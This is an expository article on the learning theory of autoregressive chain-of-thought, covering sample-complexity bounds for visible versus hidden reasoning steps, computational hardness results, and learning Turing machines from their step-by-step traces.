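# Nathan Srebro and colleagues' theory of learning with autoregressive chain of thought (2025)

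## The model: one rule applied many times

The theory of learning with autoregressive chain of thought describes mathematically how a learner can acquire a step-by-step method of reasoning from examples. A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token joins the input from which the model computes the next. Models that reuse their output in this way are called autoregressive. On hard problems, they usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The theory covers how many examples and how much computation a learner needs to acquire such a method, and how much it helps if the examples include the steps as well as the answers.

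*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* gave the question the form that later work has adopted. Nirmit Joshi, Gal Vardi, Adam Block, Surbhi Goel, Zhiyuan Li, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Nathan Srebro posted the paper on arXiv in March 2025 and presented it that summer at COLT, the annual Conference on Learning Theory. The comparison between showing the steps and hiding them is much older. In *Chain-of-thought*, slides for a Columbia University course, Hsu (2025) names a 1988 paper by Rivest and Sloan as the earliest formal version known to Hsu. Rivest and Sloan showed that a learner can acquire logical circuits of moderate size when a teacher labels every intermediate step. With labels on the final answer only, the same task is as hard as breaking public-key encryption.

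### Learning from random examples

The model extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework that goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The learner knows a class of candidate functions, one of which is the target to be learned. Each example pairs an input with the target's output on it, and the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. From these examples the learner produces a predictor, whose error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new input from the same distribution.

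The definition uses two tolerances, ε and δ. The learner succeeds if its predictor has error at most ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. Some chance of failure is unavoidable, because an unlucky sample can consist of the same uninformative input repeated. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have a probability of at least 99% of producing a predictor that is right on at least 95% of fresh inputs. The sample complexity is the number of training examples that suffices for this, whatever the distribution and whichever member of the class is the target.

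All of this assumes realizable data, meaning that some member of the class generates every label without error. This is a strong assumption because it rules out noise, mistakes by the teacher, and targets outside the class. It makes a consistent learner an obvious choice. Such a learner returns any member of the class that fits all the training data. Whether that member also does well on new inputs depends on how rich the class is, because a good fit to the training data is uninformative if the class can fit any labels.

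The usual measure of richness for yes/no functions is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take the functions on the number line that output 1 at or above some cutoff and 0 below it. A single number can get either label, depending on the cutoff. For two numbers, no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. So the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many cutoffs. For a class of VC dimension d, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) starts from this classical result. Halving the permitted error ε doubles the number of examples. Greater confidence requires few extra examples, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

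### Generator, chain and answer

In ordinary PAC learning, the target maps an input directly to its label. Joshi and colleagues instead study targets that compute the label by applying one function repeatedly. This function, called a next-token generator and written f, takes any finite string of tokens from a fixed set Σ and returns one more token. The process applies f to the prompt x, appends the token f(x) to the end of x, applies f to the longer string, and so on for T rounds. The T added tokens are the chain of thought, and the last of them is the answer. The generation length T is the same for every prompt, and the process is deterministic, so a given generator and prompt always produce the same chain.

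The rest of this section uses a small example over bits. The generator outputs 0 if the last two bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. From the prompt 11, with T = 4, it runs as follows.

| Step | String so far | Last two bits | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1101 | 01 | 1 |
| 4 | 11011 | 11 | 0 |

The chain is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the answer is 0.

The learner knows the base class F that contains the generator, but not which member of F the generator is. Suppose F consists of all rules whose output depends only on the last two bits, and every prompt has at least two bits. Each rule is then a table with four entries, one for each possible ending. Each entry can be 0 or 1, so F has sixteen members. Its VC dimension is 4 because the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can take any combination of labels, but among any five strings two must share an ending, and every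 rule in F gives those two the same label.

### With the steps and without them

In end-to-end learning, each training example is a prompt and its final answer, so the learner gets only the pair (11, 0) from the run above. In chain-of-thought learning, it gets the prompt 11 followed by the whole chain 0110.

The pair (11, 0) leaves five of the sixteen rules, while the full chain leaves two. The five include the rule that always outputs 0 and the rule that outputs 1 only after 00, neither of which has much in common with the target. The full chain shows what the generator outputs after 11, 10 and 01, so only its output after 00 remains unknown. The two remaining rules are the target and "exclusive or", which outputs 1 exactly when the last two bits differ. A prompt ending in 00 would distinguish them even without its chain, since after four steps the target's answer is 1 and that of exclusive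 or is 0.

The base class F matters here as much as the chain. A linear threshold outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a cutoff. If F had contained only linear thresholds, a single chain would have identified the target, because the target is a linear threshold and exclusive or is not.

In both settings, the learner is tested on a fresh prompt, without any steps, and must predict the final token. The score depends only on whether that token is right. For example, the rule that outputs 1 only after 00 produces the chain 0010 from the prompt 11. Its second token is wrong but its final token is right, so the rule passes on this prompt. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a chain as wrong if any of its tokens is wrong. A bound on that error also bounds the error of the final answer,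 because a fully correct chain ends in the right answer. A bound on the final-answer error does not bound the error of the whole chain, and results about the two kinds of error can differ.

Hanneke and colleagues compare the two settings to two ways of learning mathematics from a master. One pupil reads only the polished proofs, while the other also watches the work that led to them, including abandoned attempts. The comparison describes well the information each pupil gets, but it makes the chains sound messier than they are in the model. A chain is an exact record of one fixed rule applied repeatedly, and it contains false starts only if the rule generates them.

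The two settings also require different mathematics. Each generator in F, run for T steps, defines a function from prompts to final answers, and end-to-end learning is ordinary PAC learning of the class of these functions. For binary tokens, its sample complexity therefore follows from the VC dimension of this derived class, which may differ greatly from that of F. Chain-of-thought learning is not standard PAC learning because its training examples contain information that is missing at test time, so the VC dimension of the derived class no longer determines how many examples the learner needs.

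Most results for binary tokens assume that the base class F has finite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues construct a base class with infinite VC dimension for which end-to-end learning requires no examples when T is even, but learning is impossible when T is odd, even if the learner sees the full chains.

### The same rule at every step

In the two-bit example, one table of four entries produced all four tokens. Joshi and colleagues call this time invariance, meaning that the same generator acts at every step. Altabaa and colleagues point out that language models have it too, since a model applies the same weights to every prefix.

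The theory's most direct precursor, Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), allowed a different predictor at each step. The first comes from a class H₁, the second from a class H₂, and so on up to H_T, and the learner chooses each one separately. Training examples include every step of the chain, so each predictor has its own inputs and correct outputs to learn from.

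Malach's guarantee for this arrangement follows from dividing up the tolerances. If each of T predictors errs with probability at most ε/T, then the probability that any of them errs is at most ε, and the same division works for δ. So if a single step needs m(ε, δ) examples, m(ε/T, δ/T) examples are enough for the whole chain. Put the classical formula in for m and the result is about T(d + log(T/δ))/ε, which grows in proportion to T, give or take a logarithm. (Malach's learner trains each predictor on correct prefixes, while at test time the predictors must continue their own output. This does no harm. If every predictor is right on the correct prefix, the generated chain never leaves the correct one.)

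Joshi and colleagues note that this growth is unavoidable for linear thresholds over d bits with a separate threshold at each step, where any learner needs on the order of d times T examples. The two-bit example shows why to expect this. With a separate table for each of four steps, the learner has sixteen entries to learn, and the chain 0110 reveals one entry in each table, leaving twelve unknown. With a single shared table, the same chain reveals three of the four entries. A longer chain would add new tables to learn in Malach's model, but would only give more evidence about the same table in the time-invariant model.

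Malach used separate predictors for a good reason: to show how much very simple predictors can compute when they generate intermediate results. A single linear threshold cannot compute even exclusive or. But T steps of generation are enough to compute a circuit of T threshold gates, with the predictor at each step computing one gate from the earlier gates' outputs in the string. Any function that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can compute has such a circuit, of a size polynomial in the machine's running time. Linear predictors with a chain of thought can therefore compute all of these functions, and can learn them efficiently when the steps are visible.

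Malach also tested the idea on multiplication, training a network of 775 million parameters, without the attention mechanism of modern language models, on products of four-digit numbers with the working written out in detail. It got 96.9% of 1,000 held-out problems exactly right. The experiment supports the claim that visible steps let simple predictors do a lot, but it does not test how the number of examples needed grows with T.

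Joshi and colleagues describe Malach's paper as their direct inspiration and its time dependence, the use of a separate predictor for each step, as its major deficiency. They compare circuits with programs. A circuit grows with the length of the computation because every operation needs its own gate, whereas a program of a few lines with a loop can run for a million steps. If one fixed rule generates the whole chain, the learner only has to find that rule, and one can hope for a sample complexity that depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on how long it runs. This is impossible with separate predictors for each step, however good the learner is.

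Time invariance also makes it harder to express a given computation with simple rules, because what the rule does next can depend only on the string. A predictor used only at step 17, by contrast, has its place in the computation built in.

The paper ends by comparing three settings on whether the number of examples needed is nearly independent of the chain's length and whether training is computationally feasible.

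- Time-invariant end-to-end learning avoids the dependence on length but is not feasible to train in general.
- Malach's time-dependent chain-of-thought learning is feasible to train, but the number of examples it needs grows with the length.
- Time-invariant chain-of-thought learning has both advantages.

On this account, time invariance reduces the number of examples needed and visible steps reduce the computation, and each has its effect whether or not the other is present. The claim about examples is less secure as stated, because for some time-invariant base classes the number of end-to-end examples needed grows in proportion to T.

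## How many examples are needed

For a finite base class F, the number of examples needed does not depend on the generation length T. Each generator yields just one function from prompts to answers, so there are at most |F| such functions. A function that errs on more than a fraction ε of prompts fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. When m is large enough, it is unlikely that any of these functions errs that often and still fits all the data, so a learner can choose any function that fits. Joshi and colleagues give a bound of (2/ε)(log|F| + log(1/δ)) examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the sixteen two-bit rules of the previous section, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is just under 300 examples. The bound holds whether or not the learner sees the intermediate tokens, because it can ignore them.

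Many classes of interest are infinite, though, and even for a finite class log|F| can be much larger than the VC dimension. Assuming only that F has VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues prove that on the order of T·d examples suffice for end-to-end learning and on the order of d log T for chain-of-thought learning, leaving out the terms for accuracy and confidence. A consistent learner achieves both bounds.

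### Counting the strings that matter

Both bounds come from counting the different ways members of F can behave on a training sample. The number of examples needed is roughly the logarithm of that count. Sauer's lemma limits the count, since it implies that a class of VC dimension d can label N strings in at most (eN/d)^d ways, which is far fewer than 2^N when N is large.

Suppose there are m training examples with visible chains. These chains have mT prefixes in total, and whether a generator reproduces all the chains depends only on its output after each prefix. Setting N = mT in Sauer's lemma and taking the logarithm gives about d log(mT/d), which is where d log T comes from.

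When the chains are hidden, different generators may continue the same prompt differently, so the count must include every string that might arise before the answer. Each prompt has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) continuations of fewer than T bits, which is just under 2^T. For the prompt 11 with T = 4, there are fifteen strings to count, compared with four when the chain is visible. With m prompts, N can be nearly m·2^T, whose base-2 logarithm is T + log₂ m.

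For some classes, the resulting linear dependence on T is unavoidable, even though this second count includes continuations that no member of F would ever produce. For every d and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a base class of VC dimension d on which any learner given fewer than dT/2 end-to-end examples has, for some target, error at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8. They call the linear dependence "extremely disappointing", and it weakens the case for time invariance, because end-to-end learning with a separate generator at every step needs only about a factor of log T more examples than their upper bound.

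### One hidden sequence

Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the linear growth with a class that contains one function for every infinite sequence of bits. If the input string is a prefix of its sequence, the function outputs the next bit of the sequence. Otherwise it outputs 0.

The class has VC dimension 1 because it cannot label any two strings in all four ways. To do so, it would need a function that outputs 1 on both strings. Each function outputs 1 only on prefixes of its own sequence, so the shorter string would have to be a prefix of the longer. The longer string would then include the bit that follows the shorter one. Every function that outputs 1 on the longer string has a sequence that begins with that string, so all of these functions give the shorter string the same label, which rules out one of the four labelings.

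After T steps, the VC dimension is T. The prompts 0, 00, 000, up to T zeros, can have any combination of answers, because a sequence can begin with T zeros and continue with the desired answers. With T = 3 and desired answers 1, 0, 1, the sequence begins 000101. The generator then produces 001 from the prompt 0, 010 from 00, and 101 from 000, so the final tokens are 1, 0, 1. A set of more than T prompts cannot have every combination of answers, because the longest prompt would already contain the answer to the shortest.

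A single example that shows the intermediate steps removes the difficulty. The chain from the prompt 000 is 101, which contains the answers to all three prompts, whereas an end-to-end example gives only one bit of the sequence.

Hanneke and colleagues also get slower growth by restricting the class. They fix a set of positions and keep only the sequences whose 1s all lie in that set or in a shifted copy of it. The VC dimension after T steps is then the largest number of these positions that fit into a window of length T. If the set consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, each one more than a square, the VC dimension is the square root of T, rounded up. They can match, to within a factor of 2, any nondecreasing growth rate r with r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂) by using other sets and placing several copies of the construction side by side. Nearly every natural rate between constant and linear meets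 these conditions. So the VC dimension of F does not determine how fast end-to-end sample complexity grows, and classes do not divide neatly into those with logarithmic growth and those with linear growth.

### When growth is only logarithmic

A stronger condition on F does rule out fast growth. Joshi and colleagues use the Littlestone dimension, from the theory of online learning. Its definition uses a complete binary tree with an input string at each internal node and two branches below it, for the outputs 0 and 1. F shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some function in F gives the outputs along that path. The Littlestone dimension of F is the depth of the deepest such tree that F shatters.

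If all nodes at the same level had to carry the same string, this would be the VC dimension, so the Littlestone dimension is never smaller. It can be infinite even when the VC dimension is finite. For example, cutoffs on the number line have VC dimension 1, but they shatter trees of any depth. Such a tree has 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and continues like a binary search, so some cutoff fits the labels along every path.

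Trees suit autoregressive generation because each output determines the generator's next input. The runs of all members of F on m prompts fit into one tree of depth m(T + 1), and a version of Sauer's lemma for trees bounds the number of ways a class of Littlestone dimension L can behave on it by (2em(T + 1)/L)^L. Since T now appears in the base and not in an exponent, end-to-end learning needs on the order of L log T examples.

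*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) settled the open question of whether that logarithm was necessary by constructing classes that attain it. The construction uses random functions. On any one string, only about one function in T differs from the majority, which keeps the Littlestone dimension low. Over T steps, however, a constant fraction of the functions differ from the majority at some step, so the final answers split the class into two sizeable parts.

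Finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient for logarithmic growth but not necessary. Hanneke and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only the continuations that functions in F produce from a single prompt. These continuations form a tree, and the autoregressive tree dimension is the depth of the largest complete binary tree that can be embedded in it while keeping nodes of the same level on the same level. If this dimension is A, a prompt has at most T^(2A) continuations instead of 2^T, and the end-to-end VC dimension is at most of order A·d·log T. One of their examples has infinite Littlestone dimension but a tree dimension of 1. Its functions output 1 only on strings of zeros, so everything after the first 1 is 0, and no prompt has more than T + 1 continuations.

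Joshi and colleagues had also asked for a dimension that separates the classes with sublinear growth from the rest. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no such dimension exists if its value must also give a bound on the growth, as the VC and Littlestone dimensions do. (Without that condition, one could trivially define the dimension as 0 for sublinear classes and infinite for the others.) If such a dimension existed, each of its finite values 0, 1, 2, ... would come with a sublinear bound. One can construct a sublinear growth rate that exceeds each of these bounds at some T, and the thinned-out sequences supply a class that grows at that rate. Because its growth is sublinear, this class would have a finite dimension, but it would exceed the bound for that dimension, which is a contradiction.

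### Removing T when the steps are visible

For chain-of-thought learning, the gap was only a factor of log T, which is about 10 for a thousand steps and 20 for a million. It mattered more in principle, because it left open whether a long chain is harder to learn than a single token. Four papers, including the original, have in turn given different answers about how many examples the learner needs, and a fifth has made the best answer practical.

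In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues used a compression argument to prove that the number of examples needed does not have to grow with T. They break each chain into T one-step examples and show that a majority vote among a few generators, each fitted to about d of the training chains, reproduces every token of every chain in the sample. One can therefore rebuild the predictor from a small part of the data, and a classical theorem guarantees that such predictors do well on new inputs. The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of generators whose outputs can take every combination as the input string varies. The resulting bound is of order d·d*, up to logarithms, and d* can be as large as 2^(d+1). Even when d* is about d, as it is for many natural classes, d² improves on d log T only if T exceeds 2^d.

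Doron-Arad and colleagues used online learning, where prompts arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and the learner predicts before it sees each correct chain. They prove that some learner makes at most L mistakes, whatever the value of T. It keeps the set of generators that fit everything so far and groups them by the chain they would produce from the new prompt. It then predicts the chain whose group has the largest Littlestone dimension. At most one group can have the same dimension as the whole set. If two did, their shattered trees could be joined under a new root, the string at which their chains diverge, to form a shattered tree one level deeper than the dimension allows. So every mistake reduces the dimension by at least 1. A standard conversion from online learning to random examples then gives a sample complexity of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε. This bound is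 infinite for classes such as the cutoffs, where L is infinite.

Without the chains, the online mistake bound is of order L log(LT), and Doron-Arad and colleagues show that nearly every growth rate in T between constant and logarithmic occurs. The online results thus resemble those for random examples, except that the worst-case growth is logarithmic in T rather than linear.

Li (July 2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that for binary tokens, (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice up to a constant factor. This is the classical rate for learning a single token, and no general bound can be better, since a chain of length 1 is a single token. The result also covers chains of varying length, such as those that stop at an end marker, as long as they always stop. The proof uses a new quantity, the parity dimension, which equals the VC dimension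 for binary tokens and does not increase when a generator runs for more steps.

Li's learner is impractical because it builds a new graph for each new prompt, and the graph is usually enormous. Its nodes are all the combinations of chains that members of F could generate on that prompt and all the training prompts. The learner links combinations that differ on only one prompt, then assigns the links directions, which determine the prediction.

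### A vote among consistent learners

In November 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reached the same rate for binary tokens with bagging. This technique from the 1990s trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Given n training chains, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Set the number of voters to log₂(2T/δ), rounded up, and use at least four. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this gives 18.
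2. For each voter, pick a random number k between about n/4 and n − 1, and draw k chains at random, with replacement, from the first k in the training set.
3. Run any consistent learner on each of these resamples and keep the generator it returns.
4. On a new prompt, take the majority vote of the generators as the next token, append it to the string, and repeat until there are T tokens.

After each vote, all the generators continue from the same string, including those that were outvoted, so one generator's mistake does not affect its later steps. More importantly, only a majority has to be right at each step, and it can be a different majority each time, whereas a single generator working alone has to be right at every step.

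The proof reduces this to learning a single token. For each prompt, it fixes in advance the step at which a consistent learner, trained on a random sample, is most likely to go wrong. A consistent learner gets every step of the training chains right, including these worst steps. Its chance of error at the worst step of a new chain therefore depends on how well one token can be learned from n examples, not on the chain length T. So on most prompts, a large majority of consistent generators is correct even at the worst step. T affects only how many generators must vote for a small random panel to be likely to match that majority at all T steps.

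A single consistent learner can do worse. Li shows that a learner that picks at random among all the generators that fit the data needs more examples for some classes, by a factor of about log T. So the d log T bound of Joshi and colleagues is essentially the best one can prove for consistent learners in general. Some can do better. Hanneke and colleagues prove that on the order of k/ε examples suffice, apart from the confidence term, if a consistent learner's output depends on only k of the training examples and stays the same when any of the others are removed. The widest-margin rule for linear thresholds is one such learner.

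The following table compares the bounds for d = 100 and T = 1,000, with constants, accuracy terms and minor logarithmic factors left out.

| Training data | Learner | Order of the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any consistent learner | T·d | 100,000 |
| Full chains | Any consistent learner | d log T | about 1,000 |
| Full chains | Compression | d·d* | 10,000 if d* = 100 |
| Full chains | Online learner, converted | L | at least 100, possibly infinite |
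| Full chains | Li's graph | d | 100 |
| Full chains | Vote of consistent learners | d | 100 |

The figure of 100,000 is a worst case over all classes of VC dimension 100, and many classes need far fewer. The vote also takes 18 evaluations per token instead of one, which the table leaves out. Altabaa and colleagues show how to avoid this after training by using the vote to generate chains for about n log(nT) new prompts and fitting one generator from F to them. That generator has the same guarantee up to a constant factor. Only the number of prompts without worked solutions now depends on T, and these are usually much easier to collect.

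All the chain-of-thought bounds in the table bound the error on the whole chain, so they also hold for the final answer. Li's lower bound for a single consistent learner may not, because it shows only that the learner may get some token wrong, not necessarily the last. It therefore leaves open whether that learner needs a number of examples that grows with log T when only the last token counts.

### Larger alphabets

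Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, not two. For a finite alphabet Σ, the bounds of Joshi and colleagues gain a factor of log|Σ| and use versions of the VC and Littlestone dimensions for more than two labels. The vote needs at most about log|Σ| times the optimal number of examples. With 100,000 possible tokens, log₂|Σ| is about 17, which is larger than the log T factor that the vote removed (about 10 at T = 1,000).

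Li's bound has no such factor, and it holds even for infinite alphabets. It uses the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which determines how many examples ordinary learning with many labels needs. This dimension can increase as the generator runs, from 2 to at least 3 for a class Li constructs. The proof therefore uses the parity dimension, which never increases and is never larger than the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension.

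When the alphabet is infinite, simple methods can fail altogether, even for a chain of one token. Altabaa and colleagues cite an earlier result on ordinary learning with many labels, which shows that some classes are learnable, but not by any algorithm that combines finitely many members of the class, as voting does. For end-to-end learning, the effect of alphabet size is less clear. When Doron-Arad and colleagues tried to extend their online bound to alphabets of more than two tokens, they also got an extra factor of log|Σ|, and they do not know of any class that needs it.

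## How much computation is needed, and where attention comes from

The bounds above limit the number of examples a learner needs, but not the time it spends searching for a generator that fits them. Joshi and colleagues show that when the chains are visible, this search is no harder than learning to predict a single token. The learner splits each chain into T examples, each pairing a prefix with the token that follows it. The chain 0110 from the prompt 11 becomes four examples: 0 follows 11, 1 follows 110, 1 follows 1101, and 0 follows 11011. A generator that fits all four reproduces the whole chain.

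Since each of the T steps in a chain gives one example of a prefix and its next token, m chains yield mT examples, and training takes a single call to a consistent learner for the base class F. If that learner runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem size, then so does training on chains, as long as the VC dimension of F is not too large. When the chains are hidden, the learner cannot list these examples, because the intermediate prefixes depend on the generator it is trying to find.

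### Linear thresholds as a test case

Linear thresholds on the last d bits show how large the difference can be. Such a generator has d weights and an offset, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum plus the offset is at least 0.

Take d = 2, with weight u on the second-to-last bit, weight v on the last bit, and offset b. The chain 0110 from the prompt 11 gives three conditions:

- u + v + b < 0, because 0 follows 11
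- u + b ≥ 0, because 1 follows 10
- v + b ≥ 0, because 1 follows 01

Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting the first gives b > 0, so every solution outputs 1 after 00. This one chain is therefore enough to identify the target among linear thresholds. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, even with millions of inequalities.

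If the learner has only the prompt 11 and the answer 0, any of the eight four-bit chains that end in 0 may have occurred. Each chain has its own system of inequalities, and the weights need to satisfy only one. With m examples, there are 2^(m(T−1)) combinations of chains to consider.

The linear program also relies on all the chains coming from one generator. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), by Joshi, Magen, Srebro, Tsilivis and Vardi, proves that learning linear thresholds can become computationally hard when the chains come from several generators, even if all the steps are visible.

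### Why hidden chains are hard

A problem with a large number of combinations may still be easy, since a clever algorithm might avoid trying them all. Joshi and colleagues rule out such an algorithm under an assumption about circuits of threshold gates, the kind that Malach's predictors compute one gate at a time. They assume that for some fixed depth (the length of a circuit's longest path from input to output), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn circuits of polynomial size to any constant error below one half, the error rate of guessing. This assumption follows from several standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of inverting RSA encryption, and from the hardness of a problem about short vectors in lattices.

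The proof turns circuits into repeated thresholds. For any circuit with s gates, depth L and n inputs, some linear threshold outputs the circuit's answer at the end of its chain. Its prompt is the circuit's input with padding that is the same for all circuits of that size. To learn an unknown circuit, one could therefore pad its inputs, attach its answers, and give the result to an end-to-end learner for repeated thresholds. If that learner ran in polynomial time, the assumption would be false. The argument covers every learner, including those whose predictor is not a repeated threshold.

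The construction is difficult because it must apply the same weights at every step to a string that keeps growing. A weight that multiplies the output of gate 3 at one step multiplies the token after it at the next step. Joshi and colleagues therefore have the chain output the gates' values one at a time, separated by long runs of zeros, so that weights meant for other gates multiply only zeros.

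A single 1 at the start of the prompt serves as a clock. At each step it is one place further from the end of the string, so it is multiplied by a different weight. On steps that should produce a zero, this weight is negative and large enough in magnitude to outweigh all the others. On steps that compute a gate, it is 0.

Each layer lengthens the runs of zeros by a factor of about s, so the number of weights d can be as large as 2(s + 2)^L(n + 1). For ten gates, twenty inputs and depth 3, that is 72,576 weights, although the circuit has at most 245 connections. At depth 10, it is 2.6 trillion. For a fixed depth, the number is still polynomial in s and n, which is enough for the hardness proof.

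Joshi and colleagues asked whether a better construction exists. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found one that needs on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps, whatever the depth. If the chain outputs gate i at step tᵢ and gate j at step tⱼ, the weight connecting them must sit tⱼ − tᵢ places from the end. Two pairs of gates the same distance apart could therefore need different weights in the same place. Magen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the steps from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. For example, the steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 have the differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A 1941 construction by Erdős and Turán gives Sidon sets of s numbers with none larger than order s².

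With this construction, learning is hard when the chains are hidden, as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The same construction uses a single threshold, applied repeatedly, to simulate any Turing machine that runs in polynomial time. If the chains are visible, a linear program can learn that threshold.

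Magen and colleagues tried a variant of this on images. Their teacher was a small neural network that correctly classified 72.15% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a single neuron, applied repeatedly, on 4,000 records of the teacher's internal activations, which took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The neuron reached 72.1% accuracy and agreed with the teacher on 99.5% of test pictures. The records are unusually informative because they include the output of every hidden unit in the teacher, so the learner can fit each unit separately. The experiment supports the claim that complete steps make the search easy, but it does not test chains that leave steps out.

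### How many examples linear thresholds need

The general bounds of the previous section give order T·d examples for hidden chains and d log T for visible ones. Linear thresholds also have a bound that does not depend on T. There are only 2^d strings of d bits, and by Sauer's lemma the thresholds can label them in at most 2^(O(d²)) ways. The class is therefore effectively finite, and order d² examples suffice in both settings. In 2025, Joshi and colleagues did not know whether hidden chains require more examples than visible ones.

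Two results from 2026 show that learning can take fewer examples when the chains are visible than when they are hidden. For visible chains, order d examples suffice. This follows from a bound that Hanneke and colleagues proved for learners whose output depends on only a few training examples. The bound applies because at most d + 1 strings determine the widest-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training strings. For hidden chains, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) proved in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* that order d² examples are necessary once T is at least d².

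Their proof arranges arbitrary labels in an m × m table, where m is proportional to d. It reads each row as a whole number in binary and stores these m numbers in the weights. Each prompt selects one row and one column, and the chain then recovers the digits of that row from left to right. For example, if the stored number is 21, the first digit is 1 because 21 is at least 16, which leaves 5. The next digit is 0 because 5 is less than 8, and the one after that is 1 because 5 is at least 4. The chain continues until it has produced 10101. The prompt's alignment ensures that the requested digit appears at step T. Since the m² prompts can have any combination of answers, the VC dimension is at least m².

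OpenAI's model GPT Astra found the main technique of this proof. The constants are large because each step of the digit extraction uses a block of 378(m + 2) bits. The construction yields more than d prompts only when d is above roughly 145,000, so it does not show that hidden chains need more examples for smaller d. It also leaves open what happens for chains shorter than d².

Doron-Arad and colleagues' second result shows a much larger effect when the generator is random. The weighted sum determines the probability that the next token is 1, and the predictor returns the more likely final answer. The VC dimension of these predictors can be exponential in d. However, the construction uses extremely long chains, and the probabilities of the two answers are so close that no realistic number of runs would be enough to tell which is more likely.

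### Three aims for a universal class

One repeated threshold can simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine, but a general theory of learning needs more than this. The number of weights in the simulation grows roughly with the square of the machine's running time, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of weights. A computation of a million steps would need about a trillion weights, however short its program is.

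This falls short of what Joshi and colleagues had hoped for from time invariance, a number of examples that depends on the program's length. In principle this is possible, because there are only about 2^S programs of S bits, and the bound for finite classes then gives order S examples. However, no algorithm can find the shortest program that fits given data if programs may run for any length of time. They therefore limited the running time to T and set three aims for a base class:

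1. Its generators can express every program of length S and running time T, with a chain of length polynomial in T.
2. The number of examples depends on S, and at most logarithmically on T.
3. Training on visible chains takes time polynomial in T.

Thresholds on the last d bits cannot meet both of the first two aims. Such a generator's next output depends only on the last d tokens, so it has only d bits of memory. A program that needs more memory requires a larger d, and therefore more examples, even if the program is short. A suitable class must contain few generators, each able to read the whole string. Joshi and colleagues considered thresholds with only k nonzero weights among d. Learning these takes on the order of k² + k log d examples, so d can be very large, but they suspect that such thresholds cannot express every program.

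### Learning a Turing machine from its steps

They chose the class of Turing machines instead. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number S of internal states. In this version, each cell contains 0, 1 or a blank. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a transition table gives the next state, the symbol to write (0 or 1) and the move (left, right or stay). The machine starts in state 1, on the blank just to the right of its input. It runs for T steps, and the last symbol it writes is the answer.

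Each token in the chain records one step of the machine as a triple of new state, written symbol and move. The prompt has the same format, as if the machine had just written the input from left to right, and begins with a special token containing a blank. The number of states, S, measures program length.

For example, a two-state machine can compute parity, which is whether the input contains an odd number of 1s. The machine moves left at every step and changes state whenever it reads a 1. When it reads a 0 or 1, it writes the same symbol back. When it reads a blank, it writes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With T = 5, it handles inputs of up to three bits. Its chains for the inputs 101 and 10 are as follows.

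| Step | 101: state and symbol read | 101: next token | 10: state and symbol read | 10: next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, blank | (1, 0, left) | 1, blank | (1, 0, left) |
| 2 | 1, 1 | (2, 1, left) | 1, 0 | (1, 0, left) |
| 3 | 2, 0 | (2, 0, left) | 1, 1 | (2, 1, left) |
| 4 | 2, 1 | (1, 1, left) | 2, blank | (2, 1, left) |
| 5 | 1, blank | (1, 0, left) | 2, blank | (2, 1, left) |

The answers are 0 for 101, which has two 1s, and 1 for 10, which has one.

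To learn the machine, the learner works out the current state and the symbol under the head for each prefix of the chain, then copies the next token into the corresponding entry of the transition table. The two chains above fill all six entries, so they determine the machine completely. If a prefix required a different value in an entry that was already full, no machine with two states would fit the data. If other chains left some entries empty, the learner could fill them with any values.

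Two chains are enough here because they happen to cover the whole table. Random inputs might be less informative, but the bound for finite classes holds for every two-state machine and every distribution of inputs. Each entry has 12 possible values (two states, two symbols and three moves), so there are 12⁶, or about three million, possible tables. For an error of at most ε = 0.1 with a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the bound is about 358 examples. The bound doesn't depend on T, so 358 examples are still enough when T = 1,002 and the parity machine handles inputs of up to 1,000 bits.

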